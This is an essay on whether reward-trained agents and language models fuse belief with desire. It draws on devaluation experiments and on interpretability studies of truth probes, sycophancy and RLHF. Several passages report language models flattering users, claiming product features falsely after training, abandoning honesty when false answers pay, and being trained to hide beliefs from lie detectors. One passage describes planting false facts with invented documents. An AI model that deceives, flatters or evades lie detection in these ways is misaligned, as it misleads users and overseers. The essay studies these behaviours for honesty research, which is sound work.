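The rat experiments distinguish two possibilities, but a learning agent has at least three ways of storing what it needs. Suppose an agent starts in state 1 or state 2. State 1 leads to state 3 and then to state 5, where the reward is 10. State 2 leads to state 4 and then to state 6, where the reward is 1. For simplicity, later rewards count in full. After enough practice, every kind of agent prefers to start in state 1.

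An agent that stores value estimates has a value of 10 for state 1 and 1 for state 2. A full planner stores each step, such as "state 1 leads to state 3", and each reward, and adds up the rewards when it has to choose.

Between these is the successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in the 1990s. For each state, the agent stores how often it expects to visit every other state later on. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the full equations. With one reward per state, they come to this:

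V(s) = M(s, s₁) × R(s₁) + M(s, s₂) × R(s₂) + …

M(s, s₁) is the expected number of future visits to s₁ when starting from s, with later visits usually counting for less, and R(s₁) is the reward at s₁. In the example, the expected number of visits from state 1 is one for state 5 and zero for state 6, so V(1) = 1 × 10 + 0 × 1 = 10.

The rewards are then swapped, so that state 5 gives a reward of 1 and state 6 gives 10. The agent relearns only from states 3 and 4, and doesn't return to 1 or 2 before the test. The value store lowers its estimate for 3 and raises its estimate for 4, but its estimates for 1 and 2 don't change, so it wrongly picks state 1. The successor agent still predicts that 1 leads to 5 and 2 leads to 6. Because it has updated the rewards, it calculates a value of 1 for state 1 and 10 for state 2, and picks state 2. The planner also picks state 2.

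The next test starts from the original setup and swaps the routes but not the rewards. State 3 now leads to 6, and state 4 leads to 5. The successor agent learns this about 3 and 4, but its stored predictions for 1 and 2 are out of date. They still show 1 leading to 5, so the agent wrongly picks state 1. Only the planner chooses correctly, because it combines "1 leads to 3" with "3 leads to 6".

| What the agent stores | Values of 1 and 2 after the rewards swap | Values of 1 and 2 after the routes swap |
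|---|---|---|
| Value estimates | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 |
| Successor representation | 1 and 10 | 10 and 1 |
| Every step and every reward | 1 and 10 | 1 and 10 |

The value store recovers only with practice from the starting states. With a learning rate of 0.5, one trip from each state brings both estimates to 5.5. A second trip from each brings the estimate for state 1 to 3.25 and the estimate for state 2 to 7.75, so the agent now prefers state 2. If the agent never tries state 2, its estimate for that state stays at 1 while its estimate for state 1 falls towards 1 but not below it, so it never comes to prefer state 2.

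Failing the test after the routes swap would be poor evidence for a besire. When the successor agent fails, its predictions are inconsistent with each other, but it still stores them separately from its rewards, so it has not merged a belief with a desire. Similarly, someone might learn that the ferry now goes to a different island and still expect to arrive at the old one when planning the whole journey from home.

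### Swapping rewards and routes in people

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, gave people this task with rewards of $10 and $1. Participants first saw both sequences from start to finish. They then saw sequences that began in the middle, with either the rewards or the routes swapped, before choosing between the two starting states. Researchers had traditionally taken success after either swap as a sign of planning, as *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* points out.

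People adjusted to both changes, but significantly better when the rewards had changed. A pure value store would have adjusted to neither change, and a perfect planner would have adjusted equally well to both. Momennejad and colleagues' results fit a mixture of planning and a successor representation.

A planner could also produce this pattern if it learned new rewards faster than new routes. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for routes. To test this explanation, Momennejad and colleagues used a third condition, policy revaluation, in which a change in reward changes which choice along the way is best.

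Suppose state 3 also has a door to state 7, which is worth nothing, so the agent never goes there. If the reward in state 7 rises to 30, the successor agent still values state 1 at 10, because it predicts no visits to state 7. A planner that learns quickly about rewards but slowly about routes should adapt easily, since no route has changed. According to the review *Predictive representations* (2024), people did about as badly in this condition as when the routes changed, and significantly worse than with an ordinary change of reward, which rules out such a planner as an explanation of their behaviour.

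Policy revaluation also shows that the two parts of a successor representation aren't entirely independent. The agent predicts no visits to 7 because it didn't previously want what was there, so its past desires have shaped its present predictions. Even so, anyone who can read the file can still edit either part without changing the other.

People's partial success with new routes may have come from replay, which means going back over the earlier sequences in memory, and from joining the old first step to the new second one. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) offers an alternative that doesn't require replay. In its model, the agent tracks how uncertain each prediction is and which predictions tend to change together, so new information about state 3 also changes what it expects from state 1. An agent can therefore pass part of a transition test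 without planning.

### What a failed test shows

An overtrained rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it would refuse to eat gives the besire theorist some evidence. Whatever keeps the rat pressing includes no separate belief that pressing produces this food, or at least none that can combine with the food's new value to change the rat's behavior. A value estimate that fuses belief and desire would explain this, but a rat could also fail the revaluation test for several other reasons.

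The outcome may not have lost all its value. In the New York snack experiment, people ate about 40 grams of the unwanted snack on average. Their ratings showed that they wanted it much less, but some of them may still have wanted a little. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, show that incomplete devaluation can lead researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits.

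An agent may also have both a belief and a desire but fail to combine them. De Wit and colleagues emphasise that the devaluation test defines habit and goal-directed control in terms of each other, so someone who keeps responding may have a strong habit or weak goal-directed control. They cite a study in which people with obsessive-compulsive disorder did badly on the test. Their errors were associated with poor knowledge of which response produced which outcome, not with their knowledge of which response to make to each signal. A person who doesn't know that the left key wins the worthless coin has an ordinary gap in her beliefs, so she has no reason to stop pressing the key, however little she wants the coin.

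Finally, the behaviour may be a habit with no belief-like content. Engineers often model habits as stored value estimates, but *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that more recent accounts, including one by Miller and colleagues in 2019, attribute them to repetition. On these accounts, each press makes the next one more likely, whatever the outcome. The strength of such a habit, like the probabilities in the policy-only robot, isn't a prediction, so it can't be wrong.

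Lowering a lever's payout can separate a value estimate from a bare habit, which a devaluation test in extinction can't do because both keep the agent pressing. Suppose an agent has learned that one lever pays 10 and another pays 6, and the first now pays 4. With a learning rate of 0.5, its value estimate for the first lever falls to 7 after one press and 5.5 after two, which is below 6, so it switches. A habit that grows with repetition would only get stronger, and so would a tendency that any positive reward strengthens, because 4 is still positive. If the agent switches because 4 is less than it used to get, it must store something about its earlier rewards, which is the beginning of a prediction.

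The evidence from people doesn't favour value estimates. De Wit and colleagues describe two studies in which the kind of learning that relies on them was unrelated to performance on a devaluation test. In the phone-app study, it was associated with goal-directed behaviour, the opposite of what the usual model implies, although this was an exploratory analysis. Some of the amphetamine-treated rats are an even clearer problem for value estimates. When also given eticlopride, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor, they kept pressing at about the normal rate even after the spoiled food started arriving again. A value estimate that worked properly should have fallen. Perhaps the drug prevented the correction, but then the rats were acting on a state that no longer responded to error and so no longer counted as belief-like.

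Even a genuine value estimate would be a poor model for a moral besire. If John learns that his donation would go to a fraudster, he should stop judging that he ought to make it, and a besire theorist expects him to lose his motivation too. Neither change requires him to send the fraudster money a few times first. The fused store fails the revaluation test because it can learn only from practice, and a state that insensitive to evidence plays only a small part of a belief's role.

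### Tests on neural networks

A neural network could appear to pass the six-state task even if it stores nothing about where states 1 and 2 lead. In a table, changing the number for state 3 doesn't change the number for state 1. A network computes both numbers from the same weights, so retraining it from states 3 and 4 may also shift its preference between states 1 and 2.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, recommend controlling for problems of this kind by putting a copy of the network through the same training steps on neutral material. Here, the copy could learn about new rewards in states that neither 1 nor 2 leads to. If the copy's preference shifted just as much, the original network's pass would be a side effect of retraining. Adams and Dickinson didn't have the advantage of identical copies, since they could only compare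 one group of rats with another.

A network may also work in a way that fits none of the three designs. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) studied a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that had learned to pick up new tasks from a record of its own experience without changing its weights. Some of its internal activity resembled value estimates but followed the layout of the space rather than predicting reward. The network also didn't plan by working through the intermediate steps. A researcher therefore can't tell which of the three stores a network has from whether it passes or fails one swap, because it may have none of them.

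Schulz and Scheuber sketch a devaluation test for language models as part of a proposal for studying compulsivity, the repetition of an action despite its unwanted consequences. Telling a model that an outcome is now worthless is easy, but its response is hard to interpret because the model was trained on many descriptions of people who stop pursuing things they no longer want, and it may be repeating that pattern. Schulz and Scheuber show how serious this problem is with an experiment in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it was given stories of trauma and fell after it was given relaxation exercises. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both changes when asked only what a person would score after reading the same texts.

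One proposed check for tendencies that come from training uses a copy of the model from before the training. A researcher describes the training to this copy. If its behaviour changes in the same way as the trained model's, the result can't be distinguished from the effect of reading a description. Applied to devaluation, the check would mean training a model by reward to use one tool, making that tool's results worthless, and comparing the model with a copy that had only read about the training and the devaluation. If the trained model kept using the tool and the copy stopped, the training would have produced a tendency that the description alone didn't.

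Such a tendency could still reflect a lack of ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this in a related experiment where an agent must reach goals on a grid. The researchers first gave the agent ordinary capability tests, then altered the grid in ways that didn't make the task harder, to see whether its behaviour stayed the same. Researchers should run a similar check on a model that keeps using a worthless tool, because it may never have identified another tool that would do the job.

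## Tests inside language models

A language model's answers don't show whether training on ratings has merged its representation of what is true with its representation of what raters approve of. But researchers can also record and change the numbers inside the network while it runs.

Suppose a model answers shoppers' questions about phones, and take the sentence "This phone supports 5G". The model's representation of whether the sentence is true is separate from its disposition to say what earns reward if four things hold:

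- Researchers can read a truth signal, meaning internal activity that differs depending on whether the sentence is true.
- The signal stays the same when they change what the model earns by asserting the sentence.
- They can change the signal without changing how the model responds to the incentive.
- They can change how the model responds to the incentive without changing the signal.

A besire could also have a readable truth signal, since it represents how things are. The other three conditions apply the separability test to a network.

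### How to read and change a network's activity

A language model turns each word, or part of a word, into a long list of numbers called activations, and alters the list through a series of steps called layers. Unlike the weights, the activations are different for each input. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information off them. One way to make a truth probe is as follows:

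1. Collect sentences whose truth nobody disputes, half of them true and half false.
2. Feed each sentence to the model and record the activations at one layer, for example over the full stop.
3. Average the activations for the true sentences, do the same for the false ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction that points from false to true.
4. Classify new sentences by how far their activations lie along that direction.

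Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two. If the true sentences average (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 1), the direction is the difference between these averages, (2, 0). Its second number is 0, so only the first number in a sentence's activations matters. A new sentence with activations of (2.6, 4) counts as true because 2.6 is closer to 3 than to 1.

An accurate probe shows that a model's activations contain the information, but the model may never use it. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this with the model that learned Othello from lists of moves. Probes of its activations misread the state of a square only 1.7 per cent of the time. However, a powerful enough probe could have recovered the list of moves and computed the board from it, even if the model did not represent the board. To rule this out, researchers edit the activations so that a black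 square reads as white, and check whether the model's next moves suit the altered board.

Researchers make such edits in two main ways. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other. They can also add a probe's direction to the activations. In the two-number example, adding (2, 0) to the average activations for false sentences, (1, 1), gives (3, 1), the average for true sentences.

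### Early truth probes

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that classified true and false sentences with high accuracy. But their sentences didn't include negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann added some, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). The probes had learned a feature that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

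Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tried to avoid this problem with simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, including negated ones. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models they studied, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified over 95 per cent of the statements about Spanish words. They also checked that the probes weren't just detecting probable text. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the largest model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. Probes trained to tell probable text from improbable text did worse than chance on some sets of negated statements.

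They then tested whether the models used these directions. They asked a model to label statements about Spanish words as true or false, and added a probe's direction to the activations for the false ones. They scored the effect as 0 if the model's labels didn't change, and as 1 if it called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one direction scored 0.85. It was the difference between the average activations for true and false statements about cities, including negated statements. Subtracting it from the activations for true statements, to make the model call them false, scored 0.97 on the equivalent scale. Logistic regression, a common way of fitting probes, gave a direction that scored only 0.33 and 0.52 on the same tests. The two probes were about equally accurate, so accuracy is a poor guide to which direction a model uses.

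The direction from probable and improbable text scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same model, so changing a model's "true" and "false" labels isn't enough to show that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from related features such as being commonly believed, because the statements they tested were uncontroversial. For the same reason, they can't distinguish truth from what a rater would approve of.

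Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like representation, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it treats rewordings alike, gives opposite results for a sentence and its negation, and covers combinations of sentences.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across different subjects.
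- **Use:** the model relies on it, in the way appropriate for a belief, when it works out what to say.

A state could do well on all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief and still be a besire, because none of them requires the state to stay the same when the reward changes. They point out that true beliefs would help a model whether it aimed to tell the truth or to deceive people. To find out whether a model's beliefs are separate from what it pursues, researchers have to vary what it pursues.

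### Crossing truth with reward

Researchers could turn the phone example into an experiment by training the model for two shops. One shop rewards the model for saying that a phone supports 5G and penalises it for saying that the phone doesn't, and the other does the opposite. Every phone appears in both shops, and half the phones support 5G. This gives a two-by-two design, in which the claim that a phone supports 5G is true or false and making that claim earns a reward or a penalty.

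A probe trained only where truth and reward agree can't show whether the two are separate. Suppose the model has a truth number, which is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one, and a separate reward number, which is 2 if asserting the sentence earns a reward and 0 if it earns a penalty. If every training sentence is either true and rewarded or false and penalised, the averages for the two groups are (1, 2) and (0, 0), and the probe's direction is the difference between them, (1, 2). The probe's score is then the truth number plus twice the reward number, and a sentence counts as true if it scores above 2.5.

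| Sentence | Truth number | Reward number | Score | Classified as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, rewarded | 1 | 2 | 5 | True |
| True, penalised | 1 | 0 | 1 | False |
| False, rewarded | 0 | 2 | 4 | True |
| False, penalised | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |

The probe correctly classifies all the sentences it was trained on but misclassifies all the others. A researcher might conclude that the model's beliefs follow the reward, even though the reward never affects this model's truth number. Training the probe on equal numbers of all four kinds of sentence prevents this. The true sentences then average (1, 1) and the false ones (0, 1), so the probe's direction is (1, 0) and it ignores the reward number.

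Researchers could train a second probe on the same sentences to detect whether asserting each one is rewarded. There are four possible results.

| Can a probe read truth when the incentive is the same? | Can a probe read the incentive when truth is the same? | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model has separate information about truth and about reward |
| Yes | No | It represents truth, and its response to reward may be a tendency stored in the weights |
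| No | Yes | On this topic it tracks what pays and has lost track of what is true |
| No | No, but one signal is high if both are favourable and low if neither is | Truth and reward have merged |

The last pattern is the one a besire theorist should look for. It would still be weak evidence, since the probes may have missed a distinction that the model encodes in a more complicated way. Finding both kinds of information would also be inconclusive, because information about what is rewarded is belief-like, and the desire-like part is the incentive's effect on the model's output.

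That is why the experiment also needs interventions. Suppose the model says yes for 95 per cent of phones with 5G in the shop that rewards a yes and 55 per cent in the other shop. For phones without 5G, the figures are 60 and 20. If the belief-like and desire-like parts are separate, pushing the truth signal for the 5G phones towards false should lower their figures to about 60 and 20, leaving the gap between the shops at 40 points. Editing the activity that registers which shop it is should make the model answer as it would in the other shop, without changing the truth probe's reading.

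### Truth before and after training on ratings

The phone example resembles an experiment by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) in *Machine Bullshit*. They made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios in which an assistant helps someone shop. According to the assistant's information, the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted in one version and lacked it in another. In the third, the information didn't cover that feature. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which in this case trained the models to satisfy the user immediately. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8b.

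| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the model still claimed the feature 30 percentage points more often when the product had it than when it didn't, down from 76 points before training.

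Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model believed by asking it a multiple-choice question and recording the probability it gave to each answer. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the size of the correlation between this probability and what the model claims. The index is 1 if the model's claims don't depend on its beliefs, and close to 0 if the model consistently says what it believes or consistently says the opposite. The index rose by 0.285 after training. They conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

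This is evidence that a model's beliefs and assertions can differ, but the beliefs were estimated from its answers to multiple-choice questions, which training could also have changed. An activation probe would be less exposed to that problem. Training also favoured claiming the feature whether or not the product had it, so there was no comparison case with a different incentive.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) trains truth probes on the activations of a model that has only learned to predict text, then applies them to later versions of the same model that have been further trained as assistants. These probes work almost as well as probes trained on the later versions. However, training seldom rewards assistants for getting plain facts wrong, so the comparison mostly covers cases where truth and reward agree.

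### When a false answer pays better

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) deliberately rewarded a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, for false answers. They gave it logic puzzles in which it had to determine whether a goal followed from a list of facts and rules. If the model answered that the goal followed, it received a fixed reward even without a valid proof. If it answered that the goal didn't follow, it received a reward only if it also gave a correct list of everything that did, which a program checked.

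At the start of one version, 77 per cent of the model's lists were correct. Suppose the fixed reward is 1 and a correct list earns 1.1. On a puzzle whose goal doesn't follow, the false answer always earns 1, while the honest answer earns 0.77 × 1.1 on average, or about 0.85. If a correct list earns 1.5 instead, the honest answer earns about 1.16 on average. Honesty "collapsed" if the model gave the honest answer on at most 20 per cent of the puzzles where that answer was correct. Across seven conditions, including tests with computer code and school mathematics, this never happened when the honest answer was worth more than the false one at the start. When it was worth less, honesty usually collapsed unless the model got better at the lists in time.

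In the most relevant result, a truth probe that Bottman and Oblomkov trained before the reinforcement learning could still read the truth on the puzzles with shorter proofs after the model's honesty had collapsed. By then the model was saying "it follows" to nearly everything, so the probe can't have been reading only the answer the model was about to give. The reward had changed the model's disposition and left a readable truth signal in place, as the separability test requires. Showing that the model still used this signal would require an intervention. The design also lacks one of the four combinations, because saying truthfully that a goal followed always earned some reward.

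In the tests with code, models had to say whether a program was correct or contained a bug. When an honest report of a bug earned three times the fixed reward, two models labelled only 45 and 52 per cent of correct programs as correct. Calling a correct program buggy was false and earned no reward, so the models followed neither truth nor reward on those programs. Training had apparently strengthened a general tendency to say "buggy".

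Anyone running the two-shop experiment would also need to track how the incentive changes over time. In a control condition, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded the honest answer at random instead of using the checker, with the same average reward at the start. When the honest answer's average reward began at 0.95 of the false answer's, all four runs with the checker ended between 68 and 85 per cent honest, while honesty collapsed in all four runs with random rewards. With the checker, the model could increase its reward by improving its lists, so the incentives in the two conditions were equal only at first.

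### Agreeing with the user

Many researchers have looked inside models for the causes of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compares a model's activations on a plain question with its activations when the user adds an opinion. Copying late-layer activations from the plain question into the run with the opinion cut sycophancy in a Llama model by 36 per cent. The reverse swap produced sycophantic answers to plain questions up to 47 per cent of the time. These activations affect the answer, but the swap replaces whatever the layer carries about both the facts and the opinion, so it doesn't separate their effects.

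*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that the attention heads (components that move information between words) that mattered for sycophancy also tended to matter for lying. Patching heads one at a time in three models of up to 8 billion parameters gave correlations of 0.49 to 0.93 between the heads' effects on sycophancy and their effects on lying. This fits the idea that a sycophantic model represents its answer as false. But the same heads might help to produce any wrong answer under instruction or pressure, whatever the model represented as true.

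Other probes measure sycophancy itself. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a model will give in to the user, then uses the probes' directions to change the model's behaviour. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), probes estimate how far a reasoning model leans towards the right answer or the user's wrong one at each sentence of its reasoning. They explained 74 per cent of the variation in one model and 48 per cent in the smallest. This lean combines whatever the model represents about the facts with the effect of the user's suggestion, much as the lunch robot's 9 for the lift combined a probability with a reward.

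The clearest evidence against a stable truth signal is in *Not Just RLHF* (2026). It trains a probe to read the right answer to four-way multiple-choice questions, where guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. It then applies the same probe when a user or a "jury" of peers presses the model to choose a wrong answer.

| Source of pressure | Model gives in | Probe reads the right answer |
|---|---|---|
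| Jury, presented as a tool's output (weak version) | 99.75% | 0.5% |
| Jury, presented as the assistant's own words (strong version) | 97.75% | 1.5% |
| Anonymous jury (strong version) | 81% | 18.3% |
| User | 44% | 35.5% |

If the probe measures what the model represents as true, the juries reversed that representation. But the probe may instead measure the answer the model is about to give. It was applied at the last layer, just before the answer, and was trained on questions without pressure, where the right answer and the model's answer would usually have been the same. In the jury conditions, the probe was right about as often as the model resisted the pressure, as this second explanation predicts. The two rates match less closely for the user's assertion. A probe trained on all four combinations of truth and pressure would help decide between the explanations.

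Even a real change in the truth signal wouldn't show that the signal had merged with a desire to please, because a user's opinion and a jury's agreement are also evidence. Someone who hears that several competent people disagree with her may reasonably become less confident. An experimenter could avoid this problem by tossing a coin to choose which answer earns points, since the toss isn't evidence about which answer is true.

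### Changing what a model represents as true

Most of these experiments so far change the incentive or the social pressure and look for an effect on the truth signal. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) instead changed what a model represented as true. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. Their most successful method was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

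A model trained this way used the false temperature when it wrote software for an oven and when it estimated a bakery's maintenance costs. Such models usually kept their false facts through four rounds of argument with another model. They were less reliable when the fact contradicted basic science. One used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems but called the law false when asked to find the errors in a text.

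Slocum and colleagues then applied a probe trained on 200 true and false statements of general knowledge. It usually classified the implanted fact as true and the original fact as false, except when the implanted fact was among the most blatant falsehoods. It did the same when the researchers had only asserted the fact in a persuasive prompt, although the model often dropped those claims when challenged. The probe can therefore classify a claim as true whether the model's belief in it is stable or soon abandoned.

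In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, and added 20 topics with no implanted facts. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. These probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. They warn that a probe identifying an implanted fact doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The invented documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary text does, and the probes may have detected those words.

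Implanting facts would suit the two-shop experiment, because the documents change what the model represents as true without rewarding it for saying anything. Researchers could implant the false fact that a phone supports 5G and check whether the gap between the shops stayed the same. It would be easier to train the model to accept whatever appears in a marked part of its prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) finds that this works better than ordinary prompting, but that the resulting beliefs don't hold up as well when someone argues against them. If the model dropped the belief too easily during the two-shop experiment, researchers might mistake the change for an effect of the reward.

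### Looking for the reward

A direct test would also need to find where the model represents reward. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small set of "value neurons" predicts how much reward the model can expect, and that a set of "dopamine neurons" responds to errors in that prediction. Both are named after parts of the brain's reward system. The value neurons can also predict, before the model writes its answer, how confident it will be.

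We should expect that overlap if the model is rewarded for being right. If it gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and its credence in its answer is 0.8, its expected reward is also 0.8. A neuron that tracks either number will track the other. Rewarding only wrong answers would separate them, because the same answer would then have an expected reward of 0.2 while the model's confidence stayed at 0.8. Once the model had learned the new rule, a neuron that tracked expected reward would move to 0.2, while one that tracked confidence, which is a belief-like state, would stay at 0.8. Even the activity of a neuron that tracked expected reward would only be a prediction, like the lunch robot's value estimates. To find out whether it also motivates the model, researchers would have to raise the neuron's activity for one answer and see whether the model became more likely to give that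 answer.

### From one model to another

Most of these results come from models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, and models of similar size can give different results. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trains separate probes for sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions, then tests each on the other kind. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, every probe scored above 0.9 on the kind it was trained on. Scores on the other kind were lower by 0.06 or 0.07 in Gemma-3-12B and by 0.22 or 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B, so a single probe for sycophancy would work much less well in the Llama model.

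How the user pressures the model may also matter. According to *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), earlier studies had not established whether the same components respond to different ways of stating an opinion, or whether the effect depends on the opinion repeating the answer's wording. A probe that works when the user says "I think it's B" might fail when the user gives a reason without naming an option.

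Training can also change a model in ways that a prompt doesn't. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 31 models prompted to lie and found that the detectors did better on more capable models. Every detector that used activations or answer probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to hide beliefs that showed up in their written reasoning. Only a judge that read the reasoning still did well, with an accuracy of 0.82 averaged over lies and honest answers, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible there.

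The incentive in the two-shop experiment should therefore come from training, as it did in the logic puzzles. Even if a model can ignore a prompt that offers it points for a false answer, it may still have merged truth and reward on topics where raters preferred a falsehood throughout its training.
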